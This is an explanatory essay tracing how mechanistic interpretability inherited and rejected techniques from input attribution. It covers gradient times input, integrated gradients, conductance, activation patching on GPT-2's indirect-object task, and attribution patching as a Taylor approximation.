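# From attribution methods to mechanistic interpretability: what was inherited and what was rejected

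## Attribution scores, activation patching and circuits: the basic terms

Interpretability researchers try to explain why a trained neural network produces the outputs it does. Between about 2016 and 2021, most explanations were input attributions, which score each part of the input (such as a pixel or a word) by how much it contributed to the output. In mechanistic interpretability, a younger branch of the field, researchers try to reverse-engineer the computation between input and output into parts that a person can follow. They have tended to define their work in opposition to attribution, but some of their everyday tools use formulas that attribution researchers wrote down first. How much carried over varies from tool to tool, and distinguishing what was inherited from what is merely similar requires some familiarity with how both kinds of method work.

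### Scoring the inputs

For a network that maps inputs $x_1, \dots, x_N$ to a single number $f(x)$, such as an image classifier's score for "dog", an input attribution assigns one number to each $x_i$. For images, researchers usually display these numbers as a heatmap over the picture, called a saliency map. Most authors write "feature attribution", where "feature" means a part of the input. In mechanistic interpretability, "feature" refers to something inside the network, so "input attribution" is less ambiguous.

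The bluntest way to get a score is to cover up part of the input and run the network again. Zeiler and Fergus did this in 2014 by sliding a grey patch across an image and recording the probability of the correct class at each position. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, point out that methods of this type can take hours on a single image, since every perturbation costs another run. The gradient is much cheaper: one forward pass and one backward pass give the derivative $\partial f/\partial x_i$ for every input at once. But the derivative measures sensitivity, i.e. how fast the output would change if someone nudged $x_i$ a little, and that is a different quantity from the contribution $x_i$ actually made. To estimate a contribution one has to pick a baseline $b$, a reference input such as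 a black image, and multiply the gradient by the difference between input and baseline:

$$\text{contribution}_i = (x_i - b_i)\cdot \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}$$

With a baseline of zero this is the method known as "gradient times input".

Ancona and colleagues show why the multiplication matters with a linear model that predicts an investor's capital after ten years from two investments, $C = 1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$. If the investor puts 100,000 dollars into the first and 1,000 into the second, the model predicts 115,000 dollars. The gradients are 1.05 and 10 whatever the amounts, so an extra dollar should go into $x_2$. Measured from a baseline of zero, though, $x_1$ contributed 105,000 dollars of the final capital and $x_2$ only 10,000. Both rankings are correct, because the first compares the return on the next dollar and the second compares how much of the final capital came from each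 investment.

The contributions also depend on the baseline. If we extend the example slightly and compare with an investor who put in 90,000 and 1,000, $x_1$ gets a contribution of 10,500 and $x_2$ gets zero, although neither the model nor the input has changed.

Once the baseline is chosen, linear models leave little room for disagreement about attribution. The contributions add up exactly to $f(x) - f(b)$, a property that attribution researchers call completeness. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) proves that any method satisfying completeness and two further axioms equals gradient times input on a linear model, and gradient times input plus a remainder on a smooth nonlinear one.

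The remainder can be large. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) gives the standard example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At an input on the flat part, the gradient is zero, so the formula gives a contribution of zero, even though moving from the baseline to that input changed the output from 0 to 1. Integrated gradients, the method that paper introduced, instead averages the gradient along the path from baseline to input. Interactions between inputs cause a separate problem, because one number per input leaves too few degrees of freedom to describe how inputs act in combination. Ancona and colleagues prove that, unless the model behaves linearly, none of the methods they compare can correctly predict the effect of removing every possible subset of inputs.

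### Inside a transformer

Most mechanistic work concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each into a vector, its embedding. At each token position, the embedding is the starting value of a running total called the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. These additions come from attention heads and MLP layers, also called feed-forward layers. Attention heads carry information between positions. Each head computes weights over the current and earlier positions, then writes a transformed mixture of what it reads there. MLP layers process each position separately, passing its vector through a set of neurons. After the last layer, a matrix converts the residual stream at the final position into logits, one raw score for each token in the vocabulary, and a softmax function turns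 the logits into probabilities for the next token.

Each component adds its output to the residual stream, so a logit is, apart from a normalisation step, the sum of separate contributions from each head, each MLP layer and the original embedding (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024, *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*). Input attribution needs one small adjustment for these models. The gradient of a logit with respect to a token's embedding is a vector, so gradient times input becomes the dot product of the gradient and the embedding, which gives the token a single score.

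In mechanistic interpretability, a feature is a property that the network represents internally, such as "this name has already occurred". It is usually represented as a direction in the network's activations, which need not align with any single neuron. Ferrando and colleagues acknowledge that the field has no agreed definition; a feature is usually taken to be a human-interpretable property of the input, but some researchers want to include features that no human would recognise.

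"Circuit" also has no single definition. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, treat the model as a graph whose nodes are components such as heads and neurons, and define a circuit as a subgraph responsible for some behaviour. They note that this is coarser than the 2020 definition by Olah and colleagues, in which the nodes are features. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, uses a deliberately loose definition, in which a circuit is an arrangement of parameters that takes some features in and computes new ones. He shows why the term is hard to make precise with the example of a model that capitalises words after a full stop using a separate neuron for each letter of the alphabet, which could count as one circuit or 26. For most purposes, a circuit is a set of components or features, with the connections between them, that carries out a particular behaviour.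 Readers have to tell from context which kind of node an author means.

### The indirect object task

Wang and colleagues studied a task they named indirect object identification (IOI) in GPT-2 small, the smallest of OpenAI's 2019 GPT-2 models, with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. A typical prompt is "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to". The right continuation is "Mary", the name that occurs only once. Across 100,000 prompts built from templates, GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The right name's logit was higher by 3.56 on average, and a gap of that size makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one.

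Their explanation involves 26 attention heads in seven groups, three of which perform the main steps. Duplicate-token heads, active at the second "John", detect that the name has occurred before. S-inhibition heads ("S" for subject) carry that information to the end of the sentence, where they steer the name-mover heads' attention away from "John". The name-mover heads then attend to "Mary" and raise its logit.

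The task is a toy, and it is appealing largely because it is so narrow. The answer is a single token, and experimenters can vary names, places and sentence order one at a time. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) still uses it for those reasons, and because its results can now be compared with a body of earlier findings.

### Activation patching, step by step

Activation patching is used to find which internal activations carry the information that decides the answer. It needs two prompts that differ in one detail. The clean prompt is the sentence above. The corrupted prompt changes the second "John" to "Mary", giving "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave the bag to", and the right answer becomes "John". The metric is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John", which is positive on the clean prompt and negative on the corrupted one.

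1. Run the model on the clean prompt and store all its activations.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt and record the metric.
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but at one chosen place overwrite the activation with the stored clean value. Everything downstream of that place recomputes as normal.
4. See how far the metric has moved towards its clean value, then repeat for the next place.

If the metric is +3 on the clean prompt and −3 on the corrupted one, a patch that raises it from −3 to +1.5 recovers three quarters of the gap.

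Nanda patches the residual stream one layer and one token position at a time. In the early layers, only a patch at the changed name has any effect. Around layers 7 and 8, the effect moves to the last token of the prompt and stays there. Part of this is trivial, because the two prompts are identical up to the changed name, so patching earlier tokens cannot do anything, and the model predicts the answer from the last position, so the information has to end up there. The informative part is the abrupt move, with no effect at the tokens in between. The layers where it happens also fit the circuit, since they contain the S-inhibition heads that Wang and colleagues found.

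The map shows where the information is at each stage, but not what the model computes from it. GPT-2 small might work out at the second "John" that the name is a repeat and send that result forward, or it might send the name "John" forward and check for repeats only at the end. As Nanda notes, the patching results would be consistent with either, and it took further experiments on individual heads to support the first explanation.

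The choice of corrupted prompt also determines what the experiment can detect. Whatever the two prompts share, such as English text or a sentence that calls for a name, drops out of the comparison. This is intended, but it can hide things that matter. Suppose the corrupted prompt were "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the bag to". The answer still changes to "John", but the indirect object is now the later of the two opening names in both prompts, so the experiment could not detect a signal about its position. Missing that signal would matter because Wang and colleagues found that the S-inhibition heads pass on both the identity and the position of the repeated name, and that position has the larger effect.

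The logit difference is unaffected by components that raise both names' logits equally, and it is close to linear in the residual stream, which makes partial effects easy to read. But a patch that only disrupts the corrupted run will also push a metric of −3 towards zero. Overwriting all the logits with zeros would count as recovering half the gap. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, trust the logit difference more than other metrics but still recommend checking the two logits separately.

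### Two directions, two questions

The procedure above copies clean activations into a corrupted run. Heimersheim and Nanda call this denoising, and it tests whether an activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Copying corrupted activations into a clean run, which they call noising, tests whether an activation is necessary to maintain the behaviour. The two tests are not symmetric, and the reason is easiest to see in a made-up circuit where a component C depends on two others, A and B.

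| How C depends on A and B | Denoise A alone | Noise A alone |
|---|---|---|
| C needs both (AND) | No effect: B is still corrupted | Behaviour breaks |
| C needs either (OR) | Behaviour restored | No effect: B is still clean |

So denoising one component at a time misses A and B in an AND arrangement, and noising one at a time misses them in an OR arrangement. A researcher who patches in only one direction may conclude that an important component does nothing.

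GPT-2 small has a real example of something close to an OR gate. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all the name-mover heads by replacing their outputs with averages from other prompts, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads that had been mostly inactive in this role took over. On that test alone, the name movers look almost dispensable. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest thinking of these backup heads as OR gates, but note that the compensation is usually partial. They cite work by McGrath and colleagues in which backups restored about 70% of the lost effect. Compensation of that size makes the original component look less important but doesn't hide its role entirely.

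Their example for AND is a toy circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron that reads both words raises the logit of "Prize". The corrupted prompt consists of random words. Denoising the head has no effect, because "Peace" is still missing, but denoising the neuron alone restores the answer, because its clean value already reflects clean versions of everything upstream. Noising either component breaks the completion. A successful denoising patch therefore identifies a point that the information passes through, but the circuit that produced the information may be much larger.

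### Where patching came from

Activation patching overwrites part of a system and measures the change in the output. The idea came from causal inference, though it resembles sliding a grey patch across a photograph. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, took it in particular from work by Robins and Greenland in 1992 and Pearl in 2001. In Pearl's example, a drug gives patients headaches, and they take aspirin, which itself affects the disease. Mediation analysis separates the drug's direct effect from its indirect effect through the aspirin, the mediator.

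Vig and colleagues treated neurons and attention heads as mediators, the role the aspirin played. Given "The nurse said that", GPT-2 assigned about 3.1% to "he" and 22.4% to "she", a ratio of 0.14. With "man" in place of "nurse", the ratio rose to 13.1. To find a neuron's indirect effect, they kept "nurse" in the prompt, set the neuron to the value it takes when the prompt has "man", and measured how much the ratio changed. This is activation patching, though they didn't call it that. They mention saliency methods mainly for contrast, because these typically ignore a model's internal structure, but they acknowledge that one could in principle compute saliency for internal representations too.

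In the same month, April 2020, Geiger, Richardson and Potts published a study of language inference models. Ferrando and colleagues credit that study and a 2021 follow-up for the version of the technique called "interchange intervention". Heimersheim and Nanda also list a variant from 2019, so there may be no single inventor. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) then made the method widely known as "causal tracing" in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, citing work by Pearl and by Vig and colleagues as its basis. They used a single prompt, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", added random noise to the embeddings of the subject until the model lost the answer "Seattle", and restored one clean activation at a time. Averaged over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the noise cut the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points, and restoring a single state in layer 15, at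 the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 of those points. Meng and colleagues also ran integrated gradients on the same problem for comparison, and judged causal tracing more informative. Wang and colleagues used path patching to trace connections between individual heads, and they describe it as a generalisation of the method of Vig and colleagues.

Activation patching does resemble the older perturbation methods. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) classifies both occlusion and causal tracing as direct perturbation and argues that they differ mainly in what they perturb. It also describes the research communities behind them as having developed largely independently, and the citations support this. Patching descends from causal mediation analysis, so attribution research should not get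 the credit for it.

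## From pixels to hidden units: the break with saliency maps, 2018 to 2020

Gradient methods have a different history from patching. Attribution researchers and their colleagues began applying gradients to hidden units in 2017 and 2018, at least two years before anyone used the name "mechanistic interpretability" in public. The most elaborate attempt was *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018), an interactive article by Chris Olah, Arvind Satyanarayan and five co-authors in the online journal Distill. Its criticism of saliency maps is compatible with its use of attribution throughout.

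### Scoring channels instead of pixels

Olah and colleagues doubted that pixels were the right thing to score. A pixel's meaning depends on the pixels around it. Changing the brightness of a photograph of a dog alters every pixel value, but the photograph still shows a dog, and a single colour value is far removed from a concept like "Labrador retriever". They also found heatmaps too limited, because each one covers a single class and a bright patch over the dog's ear doesn't show what the network detected there.

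These are complaints about what to score and how to show it, so the arithmetic could stay. They applied it to the hidden layers of GoogLeNet, an image classifier with 1,000 classes. Like other convolutional networks, GoogLeNet runs the same detectors, called channels, at every position in the image, so each hidden neuron belongs to one channel and one position. For channel $c$ at position $p$, with activation $a_{p,c}$, they estimated the effect on an output $f$ as

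$$\text{attribution}_{p,c} = a_{p,c}\cdot\frac{\partial f}{\partial a_{p,c}}$$

This is gradient times input with a baseline of zero, and with a hidden neuron in place of the pixel.

Tens of thousands of neuron scores are too many to read, so the researchers added them up in two ways. Summing over channels gives one score per position, which they called spatial attribution and drew as a saliency map over a hidden layer. Summing over positions gives channel attribution, for example how much the floppy-ear detector contributed to "Labrador retriever", wherever in the picture it fired. The output $f$ can also be a unit in a later hidden layer, in which case the same product gives attribution between hidden layers. A reader could click on a channel and see which earlier channels had contributed to it and which later ones it supported. The team labelled each channel with a synthetic image that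 their Lucid library had optimised to make it fire.

Both sums lose information. If a channel adds 2 to the class score at one position and subtracts 2 at another, its channel attribution is zero, the same as a channel that never fired. The gradients were also noisy because GoogLeNet's max-pooling layers keep only the largest value in each neighbourhood. For the spatial maps, Olah and colleagues spread each gradient over the neighbourhood in proportion to the activations and cancelled out a checkerboard pattern, so the scores behind those maps are not quite derivatives of the actual network.

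"The Building Blocks of Interpretability" (2018) treated all existing attribution methods as probably not quite right, and presented its own choice as a placeholder that others could replace. The main concern was path dependence, meaning that the credit each variable gets depends on the path taken between two points. Take $f = uv$ and move from $u = v = 0$ to $u = v = 1$. If the variables move one at a time, the output stays at zero until the second variable moves, so that variable gets all the credit. Integrated gradients moves both together and splits the credit equally, but another path would split it differently.

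This problem nearly disappears between adjacent layers. Before its nonlinearity, a neuron $k$ computes a weighted sum of the activations in the layer below, $z_k = \sum_j w_{kj}a_j + \text{bias}_k$, so neuron $j$ contributes $w_{kj}a_j$ whatever the path. Olah and colleagues considered attribution well-founded there. For layers further apart, they relied on experience and gave no measurements. Attribution from the output to high-level features had seemed much more consistent to them than attribution to the input.

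### Attribution researchers move inwards

In 2018, researchers working on attribution and those studying hidden units were hardly separate groups. Qiqi Yan, who co-wrote the integrated gradients paper, was one of the Distill article's reviewers. Its acting editor, Justin Gilmer, had co-written the paper on concept activation vectors that the article cites as contemporaneous work. Several groups close to attribution research were looking for ways to score hidden units, and some of them ran the experiments that the Distill article lacked.

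Leino, Sen and colleagues (2018), in *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks*, cut a network $f$ in two at a chosen layer. The lower part $h$ computes the layer's activations $z$ from the input, and the upper part $g$ computes the output from $z$. The influence of unit $j$ is the gradient of $g$, averaged over some distribution $P$ of inputs:

$$\chi_j = \int \left.\frac{\partial g}{\partial z_j}\right|_{h(x)} P(x)\,dx$$

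The researcher chooses the layer, the inputs and the output quantity, which can be a difference between the scores of two classes. For "sports car" minus "convertible" in the image classifier VGG16, the most influential channel in a middle layer responded to the car's hard top. Later circuit work used a difference of the same form, the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John", though nothing suggests that it came from this method.

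Their most useful experiment tested the complaint about pixels quantitatively. They ranked hidden units by influence, switched them off in that order and measured how the class score fell. Then they did the same with pixels, ranked by integrated gradients. They made each ranking in two versions, one for each image and one averaged over all images of the class. The averaged ranking worked almost as well as the individual ones for hidden units, but not for pixels. This is unsurprising, since the object can be anywhere in the picture, but it is why pixel scores do not combine into an account of how a network recognises a class.

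Leino and colleagues also kept only the most influential units of one layer, set the rest to zero and used the resulting network as a detector for a single class. For chainsaws, recall (the share of real chainsaws found) rose from 0.14 in the full network to 0.71, and for pelicans from 0.65 to 0.95. Choosing units by how active they were gave only 0.21 and 0.79. The detectors used less than a quarter of the layer's 4,096 units, and for some classes 1% was enough to match the full network. These are best cases, because they searched for the number of units that gave the highest recall. Still, keeping a few parts and checking whether the behaviour remains is close to how researchers later tested circuits, although Leino and colleagues did not explain how the units connect.

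A few months later, Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018) objected in *How Important Is a Neuron?* that influence can have the wrong sign. Suppose a hidden unit computes $y = -x$ and the output is $y$. When $x$ goes from 0 to 1, the output falls by 1, but the unit's influence is $+1$. Influence is an averaged gradient, so it measures sensitivity rather than contribution.

Their alternative, conductance, extends integrated gradients to hidden units by the chain rule. An input's gradient splits into the parts that pass through each unit of a layer, and the conductance of a unit $y$ collects everything that passes through it:

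$$\text{Cond}^{y} = \sum_i (x_i - b_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial y}\cdot\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

Here $b$ is the baseline, and $\alpha$ runs along the straight line from $b$ to $x$. The conductances of any one hidden layer add up to $f(x) - f(b)$, so completeness holds inside the network as well as at the input. The sum of $(x_i - b_i)\,\partial y/\partial x_i$ over all inputs is the rate at which $y$ changes along the path, so one can compute a unit's conductance more simply by taking small steps from baseline to input, multiplying the gradient of $f$ with respect to $y$ by the change in $y$ at each step, and adding up the results. *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance* (2018) derived an equivalence of this kind soon afterwards. This was a practical improvement over the implementation by Dhamdhere and colleagues, which scaled so poorly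 that they limited one experiment to 100 images. *Which Neurons Matter in IR?* (2024) still used the faster version to find important neurons in a model that ranks search results.

The case for conductance over activation times gradient is the familiar one about saturation, plus a problem with overshooting. Let a unit $y = x$ feed into $\max(y-1, 0)$, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 1.1. The output is 0.1, but activation times gradient credits the unit with 1.1, while conductance gives it 0.1. (Dhamdhere and colleagues place the input just below 1 in their version, where the gradient is actually zero. The overshoot they describe occurs just above 1.)

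The results on real images were less clear. "How Important Is a Neuron?" removed channels one at a time from a network with GoogLeNet's architecture and measured how far the predicted class's score fell. Conductance correlated with these falls at 0.79, internal influence at 0.49 and raw activation at 0.07. Activation times gradient had the highest correlation, at 0.92. The paper calls this an artefact, because removing one channel at a time is much like taking a discrete gradient. That objection is fair if the aim is to divide the whole prediction among the channels. But the 0.92 correlation is what matters for predicting the effects of single ablations with little compute, and attribution patching later used essentially the same product for that purpose.

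Conductance was better than activation times gradient for choosing channels. When Dhamdhere and colleagues trained small classifiers to tell five classes apart using only five channels, those chosen by conductance gave 68.9% accuracy over four sets of classes, against 56.9% for those chosen by activation times gradient. With 20 channels, the gap was smaller, at 87.8% against 84.4%. They also found that removing an average of 3.7 channels out of 5,484 was enough to change the network's prediction for an image.

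All these methods score the network's existing units. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, let the user supply the concept instead. To test whether a classifier's "doctor" score depends on gender, an example from *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a user collects pictures of women and pictures without women, runs both sets through the network, and trains a linear classifier to separate their activations at some layer. The concept activation vector, $v$, is perpendicular to the linear classifier's boundary. The derivative of the class score along $v$, $\nabla g(h(x))\cdot v$, measures how sensitive the class is to the concept. In the variant that *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* (2021) describes, researchers average this derivative over all images that the network assigns to the class, and use a t-test to check whether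 random images would have given a similar average.

A concept activation vector, like a feature in mechanistic work, is a direction in activation space. But a person has to think of the concept first, whereas mechanistic researchers hope to discover their features. Dhamdhere and colleagues saw this reliance on human-defined concepts as a weakness, because the network may represent things quite differently, in which case it is unclear whether the chosen concepts include all those that matter.

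### From scores to weights

In March 2020 Olah, by then at OpenAI, and several colleagues began a series of Distill articles called Circuits with *Zoom In*. Its stated aim was to "understand the mechanistic implementations of neurons in terms of their weights", as quoted in *Mechanistic?*, a history of the field's name (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024). Weights are fixed after training, while activations and gradients vary from image to image, so an explanation in terms of weights describes what the network does in general.

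In a later talk, *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Olah compares a trained network to a compiled program that never had source code. The aim is to recover something like the missing source code. His examples come from InceptionV1 (also called GoogLeNet). He describes the network in terms of features, such as a curve or a floppy ear, the weights that connect them, and circuits, which combine the two. The weights between two neurons become readable once we know what each neuron detects. For example, if one detects a dog's head facing right and the other detects a head together with a neck, the weights show that the first excites the second when the head is on the correct side of the neck. A car detector responds to windows at the top and wheels at the bottom. Earlier curve detectors excite later ones of the same orientation and inhibit those of the opposite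 orientation. The team also wrote the whole curve circuit from scratch, based on their understanding of it.

The synthetic images from 2018 play a smaller role here. Olah compares them to variable names in a program, and the weights to the code itself. Someone who doubts that a unit detects cars can look at the window and wheel detectors that feed into it, then at the units that feed into those, and in principle continue back to the pixels.

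The circuits work has a mathematical link to the 2018 article, though Olah does not draw it in the talk. Between adjacent layers, *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* would credit neuron $j$ with a contribution $w_{kj}a_j$ to neuron $k$. Without the activation $a_j$, which is specific to one image, only the weight $w_{kj}$ remains. On this reading, the circuits work kept to adjacent layers, the only place where attribution had seemed secure, and gave up long-range gradients.

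Reading weights this way also inherited a problem, because it requires each neuron to have one meaning and many don't. In 2018, Olah and colleagues had already reported neurons that responded to a mixture of things, such as cats and cars. In the talk, Olah attributes such neurons to superposition, the hypothesis that networks represent more features than they have neurons by spreading each feature across several neurons. He expects the usefulness of mechanistic interpretability to depend on progress on this problem.

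### A name for sceptics

Saphra and Wiegreffe credit Olah with coining "mechanistic interpretability" and trace its first public use to the Circuits series. They reproduce two social-media posts from 2024 in which he explains that he wanted to separate his circuits research from other work of around 2018, "notably saliency maps", which many of his colleagues at Google Brain deeply distrusted. Shortly before he left, a senior colleague who had been put off by saliency maps told him that "all interpretability is bullshit". Olah wanted people like that to realise that his work was quite different and to give it a second look.

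Olah was recalling these events several years later, and in the talk he tells what seems to be the same story without mentioning saliency maps. But distrust of saliency maps at the time is easy to document. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* already cited work on the unreliability of attribution, and later in 2018 Adebayo and colleagues published tests in which some saliency maps barely changed after they randomised the network's weights. Olah's account of his motive fits the period well. It also means that the name "mechanistic interpretability" was partly an attempt to persuade and did not only mark a technical boundary.

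### Break or continuity

Saphra and Wiegreffe think the newer community has since given up its original goal of distinguishing itself from saliency, and that gradient-based attribution "has re-emerged" as one of its tools. Both works they cite for this are about attribution patching, which scores components. So the gradient formula came back, but the practice of explaining a prediction by its pixels or words did not, and Olah's complaint in 2018 had been about pixels. "Re-emerged" also suggests that the formula had gone away, but Olah and his co-authors had been applying it to hidden units from the start.

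Saphra and Wiegreffe's broader historical argument is stronger. In computer vision around 2020, interpretability mostly meant saliency maps, and reading circuits from weights was new. But language researchers had been studying neurons, attention heads and internal representations since about 2016, often with causal interventions. When the circuits researchers moved to language models in 2021, many of them did not engage with this existing field, although its aims and methods were similar to theirs. Saphra and Wiegreffe conclude that "mechanistic" now often identifies a community more than a method. One of their examples is a 2022 guide in which Nanda counts activation patching as mechanistic but excludes the model-editing work of Meng and colleagues, which relies on that technique.

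Zhang and colleagues see more continuity. They compare input attribution and component scoring with data attribution, which scores training examples, and argue that all three use perturbations, gradients and linear approximations but differ in what they score. Their overview puts attribution patching in the same row as gradient times input, and they offer its gaps as research ideas. For instance, second-order gradients have been used for inputs and training data but not yet for components. The overview also suggests that the field has forgotten the work of 2018. Every gradient-based method it lists for components dates from 2023, although conductance had applied the path-integral idea to hidden units five years earlier.

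The usual reply is that the techniques may be the same but researchers now want a different kind of explanation. The first explicit definition of mechanistic interpretability, from Elhage and colleagues in 2021, uses the same comparison with source code as Olah's talk. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) gives a stricter definition with four conditions. The explanation must concern the network itself, not a larger system built around it ("model-level"), and must refer to things that really exist in the network, not just helpful fictions ("ontic"). It must also trace an unbroken causal chain from input to output and be open to refutation. The paper adds a test that the explanation should correctly predict the model's intermediate values at each layer, not just its answers.

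No list of scores for pixels or neurons could pass that test. If we know that a channel contributed 30% of the "Labrador" score, we still don't know what the channel computes or which inputs it uses. By this standard, neither conductance nor the output of attribution patching would count as a mechanistic explanation. Both would be ways of finding the parts that an explanation has to cover. That seems right, and it means Zhang and colleagues can be correct about the techniques even though people now hope to build different explanations with them.

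Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that the strict definition, which requires a complete causal path from input to output, would exclude most of the early mechanistic work. It would exclude even the well-known discovery of induction heads, which are attention heads that continue repeated patterns such as "ABABA", because they account for only one part of the path. Many researchers now use "mechanistic" for any inspection of a model's internals, and on that definition *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* and the conductance paper both qualify. The field's aims changed in 2020, but its daily practice changed much less, at least in its use of gradients, so whether there was a break depends a good deal on which of the two one looks at.

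### Hidden-unit attribution in 2026

Current practice mixes attribution with mechanistic methods. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (Melander, Alaoui and colleagues, March 2026) first applies integrated gradients to the hidden layers of the image classifier ResNet-50. For each of 50,000 images, it computes how much every hidden neuron contributed to the top logit, then sums over positions to get one number per channel. It then trains a sparse autoencoder on these contributions, whereas mechanistic researchers normally train one on activations. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites its input as a combination of a few patterns from a large learned dictionary. Here each pattern, or "mode", is a group of channels that tend to affect the output together.

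Olah and colleagues had suggested something similar in 2018. They used matrix factorisation to group neurons by activation, which simplified their displays, but remarked that anyone interested in what caused the network's behaviour should factorise the attributions instead. The new results give some support to that idea. Removing 2% of the channels, chosen from the two modes most correlated with the class "black widow", greatly reduced accuracy on that class and left others largely unaffected. Keeping only those channels produced a network that could recognise black widows and little else. On other classes too, contribution modes picked out the relevant channels more reliably than modes learned from activations.

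The experiments also bear on the old problem of positive and negative contributions canceling when summed. In ResNet-50's early layers, channels with large positive contributions at some positions tended to have large negative ones at others, and this pattern faded in later layers. Melander and colleagues therefore separated positive and negative contributions before summing, but they built their modes only from the positive ones, which leaves out whatever the network does by suppression. They call contributions a direct causal measure, which overstates what gradients along a path of artificial images can show. The ablations are better evidence of causation, but they worked less well on a vision transformer than on convolutional networks. For large language models, they have so far only examined how the method scales.

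They describe their first step as an extension of integrated gradients and cite models of the retina from 2019 and 2023 for its earlier use on hidden neurons. They cite neither *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* nor the paper on conductance.

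## Gradient times input becomes attribution patching

Activation patching takes one run of the model for every activation a researcher wants to test. Testing the residual stream of GPT-2 small on a short prompt takes a couple of hundred runs, which is manageable, but testing every neuron separately in a large model is impractical. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) counts about 2.7 billion neuron activations in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, on one prompt of 1,024 tokens.

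Attribution patching approximates the results of all those runs with one gradient computation. Nanda worked on it at Anthropic with Chris Olah and three other colleagues, and wrote it up in 2023 as an incomplete project. The formula is essentially gradient times input with a different baseline, but it estimates the result of an experiment that researchers can run, so they can check how far off the estimate is.

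### Distance times slope

An activation $a$, such as the output of one attention head at one token, has the value $a_{\text{corr}}$ in the corrupted run and $a_{\text{clean}}$ in the clean run. If everything else up to that point keeps its value from the corrupted run, the metric depends only on $a$, so we can write it as $m(a)$. A denoising patch then measures $m(a_{\text{clean}}) - m(a_{\text{corr}})$.

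Getting the first term exactly requires another run. But close to $a_{\text{corr}}$ a smooth function is nearly a straight line, and a first-order Taylor expansion gives

$$m(a_{\text{clean}}) - m(a_{\text{corr}}) \;\approx\; (a_{\text{clean}} - a_{\text{corr}})\cdot\left.\frac{\partial m}{\partial a}\right|_{a=a_{\text{corr}}}$$

The right-hand side is the change in the activation times the slope at the starting point. For a vector, this is the sum of the element-by-element products. If a head's output changes from (0, 1) to (2, 0.5) and the gradient at (0, 1) is (0.3, −0.4), the estimated effect is 2 × 0.3 + (−0.5) × (−0.4) = 0.8.

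Computing the right-hand side takes two forward passes, one on the clean prompt and one on the corrupted prompt, and one backward pass from the metric on the corrupted prompt. The backward pass produces the gradient for every activation at once, so each estimate then takes only a subtraction and a multiplication.

This is the contribution formula for inputs, $(x_i - b_i)\cdot\partial f/\partial x_i$, with an internal activation in place of the pixel and the corrupted run in place of the black image. One detail differs. Gradient times input takes the slope at the input one wants to explain, while Nanda takes it at the baseline. In a noising patch, which copies a corrupted activation into the clean run, the slope comes from the clean run instead:

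$$(a_{\text{corr}} - a_{\text{clean}})\cdot\left.\frac{\partial m}{\partial a}\right|_{a=a_{\text{clean}}}$$

Apart from the sign, that is the older formula. If we also set $a_{\text{corr}}$ to zero, we get the product that Olah and his co-authors computed for the channels of GoogLeNet in 2018, again with the sign reversed.

### The cost

Nanda estimates the compute saved on GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers of 25 heads, or 1,200 heads. Patching each head separately at each position of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 forward passes. Attribution patching takes two forward passes and one backward pass. A backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes, so the total is equivalent to about four forward passes, or about 1/30,000 of the compute.

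He admits the comparison is somewhat unfair, because a sensible researcher would first patch each head at all positions together, then patch individual positions only for the heads that mattered. That first sweep would take 1,200 passes, still about 300 times as much compute as attribution patching needs. The gap is much larger for neurons, because there are far more of them, and for connections between pairs of components.

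Linearity also means the scores can be added. A head's score over the whole prompt is the sum of its scores at each position, and an attention layer's score is the sum of its heads' scores. Scores can't be added across layers, because later activations depend on earlier ones. The method also can't detect when two components matter only in combination, since it scores each one with everything else held fixed. With activation patching, researchers can at least patch several places together.

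### Where the straight line fails

Let the metric be $m(a) = \min(1, 2a)$, which rises with slope 2 until $a = 0.5$ and then stays at 1. The activation $a$ is 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run.

| Patch | True change | Slope at the start | Estimated change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean value into corrupted run (0 → 1) | +1 | 2 | +2 |
| Corrupted value into clean run (1 → 0) | −1 | 0 | 0 |

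The first estimate is twice the true effect. The second is worse because it gives the activation a score of zero even though the activation completely controls the metric. The integrated gradients paper described this saturation problem for inputs, and here it occurs inside the network. Denoising is not always the safer direction. With $m(a) = \max(0, 2a - 1)$, which is flat at first and rises later, the denoising estimate is zero and the noising estimate is twice the true effect.

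Nanda intended attribution patching for exploration, in which a researcher ranks all the components and then runs activation patching on the top candidates. A falsely low score is therefore worse than an inflated one, because the researcher may never look again at a component that scored zero, whereas an inflated score wastes only one run.

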